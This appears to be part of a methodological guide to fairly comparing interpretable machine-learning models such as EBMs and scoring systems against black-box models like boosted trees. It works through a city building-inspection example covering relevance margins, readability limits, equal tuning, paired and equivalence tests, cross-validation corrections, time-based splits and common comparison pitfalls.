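Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend a complex model only if its performance gain over a simpler one is "both significant and relevant". Whether a gain is relevant depends on how the model will be used, so the people who will use it should decide how large a gain would matter before they see the scores. If they decide afterwards, anyone who prefers the readable model can set the threshold just above the observed gain.

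The city's inspectors say they would give up a readable model only if the other model found at least 65 more faulty buildings a year. If the scores of faulty and sound buildings follow two bell curves of equal width, losing 65 correct selections out of 2,500 corresponds to a fall in AUC from about 0.85 to 0.83, so the margin is 0.02.

Researchers often use a conventional margin instead. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) treats two classifiers as practically equivalent if their mean accuracies differ by less than 0.01. A conventional margin is better than none, but one extra mistake per 100 cases matters far more in cancer screening than in film recommendations.

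### Step 3: Define a readable model

The city also needs a limit on the EBM's size. Without one, the analyst could keep adding terms until the EBM matched the boosted trees' accuracy but was too large for the inspectors to read. The inspectors accept at most 12 curves and three heat maps, and they require that more past complaints never lower a building's predicted risk.

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, propose three counts that apply to any model class: the inputs that affect the predictions, the pairs of inputs that interact, and the inputs whose effect rises in some places and falls in others. They warn that a model with low counts can still be complex. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa and colleagues compare model sizes only within a class, counting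 the nonzero weights of linear models and the nodes of trees. They limited trees to a depth of six, which still allows 64 leaves, about nine times as many as the INSEAD study did.

Some interpretability scales rest on assumptions that help determine whether a test finds a tradeoff. Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, predicted bicycle traffic in four cities and ranked the models' interpretability first by type and then by number of parameters. On this scale, a model of a higher-ranked type always counts as more interpretable than one of a lower-ranked type, however many parameters each has. Among the intrinsically interpretable models, they found that those ranked as more interpretable predicted less well, but this result depends partly on the assumed ranking of types.

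### Step 4: Tune both kinds of model with equal effort

Before any tuning, the city sets aside two groups of records for testing: last year's 1,000 inspections and a random 1,000 of the 6,000 earlier ones. All records for one building must stay in the same group, or models will score better for recognising buildings they have already seen. Several records for one building also provide less evidence than the same number from different buildings. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases if the model is meant for new people.

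The analyst then tunes every candidate on the remaining 5,000 records, with the same time limit and number of trials. Billa and colleagues allowed each model up to 50 trials and 100 minutes per dataset. They often found EBMs more accurate than IGANN, another GAM, although the paper that introduced IGANN had reported several wins over the EBM. They attribute the difference to that paper's settings, which excluded pair terms from the EBM.

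Logistic regression has few settings to tune, and most of its potential improvement comes from better columns, such as the brackets in the FICO data. The analyst should therefore spend time improving the columns, in addition to giving each model the same number of tuning trials, and should give the improved columns to every model.

Researchers should not use the test records to choose settings. When Roth picked the best of ten configurations by their test scores, the reported AUC was 0.040 higher on average than for a configuration picked at random. For datasets of typical size, Roth attributes about 90% of this gain to luck. The inflation also differs across model classes. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised a random forest's AUC by 0.016 but did not change that of logistic regression, which gives the same model every time.

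### Step 5: Plot the frontier

A candidate is on the accuracy-interpretability frontier if no other candidate is better on one measure without being worse on the other. The analyst plots size against AUC, using scores from the tuning data so that the test records remain unused. The city's results might look like this:

| Candidate | Parts to read | AUC in tuning | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
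| Scoring system | 6 rows | 0.803 | yes |
| Single tree | 8 leaves | 0.790 | no |
| Logistic regression | 12 weights | 0.821 | no |
| EBM, curves only | 12 curves | 0.834 | yes |
| EBM with pair terms | 12 curves, 3 heat maps | 0.845 | yes |
| Large EBM | 40 curves, 60 heat maps | 0.846 | yes |
| Boosted trees | 600 trees | 0.853 | yes |

The tree can be ruled out because the scoring system is both shorter and more accurate. Logistic regression can be ruled out only if the analyst considers a curve no harder to read than a weight. The plot also shows where extra size stops bringing much improvement. Going from the scoring system to 12 curves gains 0.031, but the large EBM has 85 more parts to read than the one with three heat maps and gains only 0.001, which could easily be due to chance.

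Schneider and colleagues automate this search. Their program tunes the choice of inputs, the permitted interactions and the direction of each effect, and one run returns a set of models along the frontier.

The large EBM exceeds the inspectors' limits, so the city runs the final test on the boosted trees and the EBM with three heat maps.

### Step 6: Compare the models on the same cases

On the 1,000 earlier test buildings, the boosted trees have an AUC of 0.851 and the EBM 0.842, each with a standard error of about 0.013. If the city had tested the models on different buildings, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.018. But it tested both on the same buildings, and the models tend to make errors on the same ones, so much of the sampling error cancels out in the difference. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two AUCs, the standard error of the difference is only 0.006.

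The difference is 0.009, with a 95% interval from about −0.003 to 0.021. The interval includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that the boosted trees are better. It also hasn't shown that the models are equal, because a true difference of 0.018 would fit the data as well as a difference of zero.

Published comparisons can have the same ambiguity. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), a compact model averaged 0.012 lower AUC than XGBoost and did worse on 23 of 40 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper sensibly describes this as a tradeoff between compactness and performance rather than a tie.

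If a margin is set in advance, two models can be tested for equivalence. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes a test that assumes a relevant difference unless the data rule it out. At the usual 5% level, two models pass if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. For the city, this interval runs from −0.001 to 0.019, which is within the margin of 0.02, so the city can treat the models as equivalent and choose the EBM. If the whole interval had been above 0.02, the boosted trees would have had a relevant lead. Any other result would have been inconclusive.

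With a margin of 0.01, the same data would be inconclusive. Even if the models were truly equal, a test with a standard error of 0.006 would show equivalence within 0.01 only about 2% of the time. The city would need about 3,100 test buildings to raise that chance to 80%.

Knopov and Shvai had this problem in earlier work. Two training methods for a neural network differed by less than 0.006 in AUC, but with two training runs each, the researchers could not show equivalence within 0.01. They later calculated that such an experiment had about a 3% chance of success and that they would have needed 12 runs per method. Extra runs matter because a network's accuracy varies with the random seed used in training, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that variation. The city's interval applies only to the two models it has trained. To claim that one method is better for this kind of data, the analyst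 would have to retrain both models several times.

The second measure is precision among the 250 test buildings that each model ranks highest. The boosted trees' top 250 include 210 buildings with faults and the EBM's include 200, so their precision is 0.84 and 0.80. At these rates, selecting 2,500 buildings would find 2,100 with faults using the boosted trees and 2,000 using the EBM. This difference of 100 exceeds the inspectors' threshold of 65. The AUCs still passed the test because AUC covers the whole ranking, while the boosted trees' advantage is concentrated at the top.

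However, the estimate of 100 is based on a difference of ten buildings. If the two lists share 200 buildings, and the boosted trees are correct on 35 of their other 50 and the EBM on 25 of its other 50, the 95% interval runs from roughly 6 to 194 extra correct selections. A city that was certain it would carry out 2,500 inspections should have chosen precision in step 1, and would now need a larger test set.

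### If the scores come from cross-validation

With little data, an analyst may not be able to spare a separate test set. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the rows into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. This gives ten differences between the models, but they aren't independent, because any two of the training sets share eight-ninths of their rows. Dividing the standard deviation *s* of the differences by the square root of ten therefore makes the standard error too small. A common correction, from Nadeau and Bengio, is

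$$\text{standard error} = s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

where *k* is the number of scores and the second fraction compares the sizes of the test and training parts. For ten folds, the sum under the root is 1/10 + 1/9, or 0.211, instead of 0.1.

If the city's standard error of 0.006 had been an uncorrected figure from ten folds, the corrected one would be 0.0087. The 90% interval would run from −0.007 to 0.025, and the EBM would no longer pass. Part of that widening comes from estimating *s* from only ten scores. Repeating the procedure ten times with new divisions of the data doesn't help much. It produces 100 scores, but their uncorrected standard error would be about 3.5 times too small.

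The correction may not be enough. Roth found that uncorrected 95% intervals contained the AUC from a large held-out sample on 57% to 61% of datasets, and corrected ones on about 76%. These intervals were for the AUC of a single model, not for a difference between two. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) offers intervals and tests that become exact as the dataset grows, if the learning method is stable enough. A separate test set is simpler when there is enough data for one.

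### Step 7: Repeat the comparison on later data

To see how the models cope with change, the city runs the same comparison on last year's inspections, which neither model has seen.

Testing on later data can lower both models' scores while leaving the gap between them almost unchanged. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of predicting clicks on advertisements, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.7455 on random test data and a deep network had 0.7570. On the following day's data, the AUCs were 0.7320 and 0.7431. Both fell by about 0.014, so the gap only narrowed from 0.0115 to 0.0111.

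In other cases the gap changes. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, compared random and time-based splits of industrial data and found that XGBoost's lead over simple neural networks shrank on several datasets when the test rows came later. The simplest model, a linear one, still did worse than XGBoost at predicting loan defaults on later cases, with an AUC of 0.817 compared with 0.867. The study included no GAM.

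Time-based splits often leave fewer rows for training, which can lower accuracy by itself, so Roth compares each one with a random split of the same size. If the city's two tests disagree, the one on later data should count for more, because it is closer to how the city will use the model. But a single later year is only one example of change, even if the city inspected many buildings that year.

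### How comparisons go wrong

| Fault | Which model it favours | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or untuned simple model | the black box | The simple model loses to a trivial rule, or improves a lot with slight changes |
| Untuned black box | the readable model | A forest loses to a single tree, or further tuning keeps raising the score |
| Leaked data | usually the more flexible model | Scores look too good, and fall after someone removes duplicate rows or a suspicious column |
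| Tiny test set | either | The interval is wide, and the winner changes with the split or the random seed |
| Single summary measure | either | Another reasonable measure gives a different winner |
| Ensemble against a single model | the ensemble | The lead shrinks when both sides average several models, or neither does |

The linear regression for brain scans in Herm and colleagues' study is an example of the first fault, and Zschech and colleagues' random forests are probably an example of the second.

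Leaks are common even in standard benchmarks. Rubachev and colleagues found them in 11 of 100 datasets. One of these contains bicycle rentals, and it is apparently the same data that gave Zschech and colleagues their largest gap between interpretable models and black boxes. Rentals in neighbouring hours are closely related, and a random split puts some of those hours in the training set and others in the test set. Part of the gap may therefore come from XGBoost's ability to fill in missing hours, which would be little use for forecasting next month's rentals.

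Duplicate rows shared between the training and test data help models that can memorise individual cases. Roth copied test rows into the training data, which inflated the AUC of an unrestricted decision tree more than that of logistic regression. The difference was 0.011 with 5% duplicates and 0.064 with 30%. The tree also gained more than random forests and XGBoost, so a leak can favour a model from a class that many people call interpretable.

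With a small test set, chance can determine which model scores higher. On about 10% of Roth's datasets, changing only a random forest's seed reversed which of two algorithms appeared better.

Averaging several models can also reverse a ranking, as Erickson and colleagues found on TabArena. In the comparison by Rubachev and colleagues, a simple neural network with specially encoded numerical inputs had an average rank of 3.8, behind XGBoost at 2.9, but an ensemble of such networks came ahead of both at 2.4. If the city would use an ensemble of boosted models in practice, it can fairly compare that ensemble with a single EBM to make its decision, but it can't attribute the whole difference to the model class.
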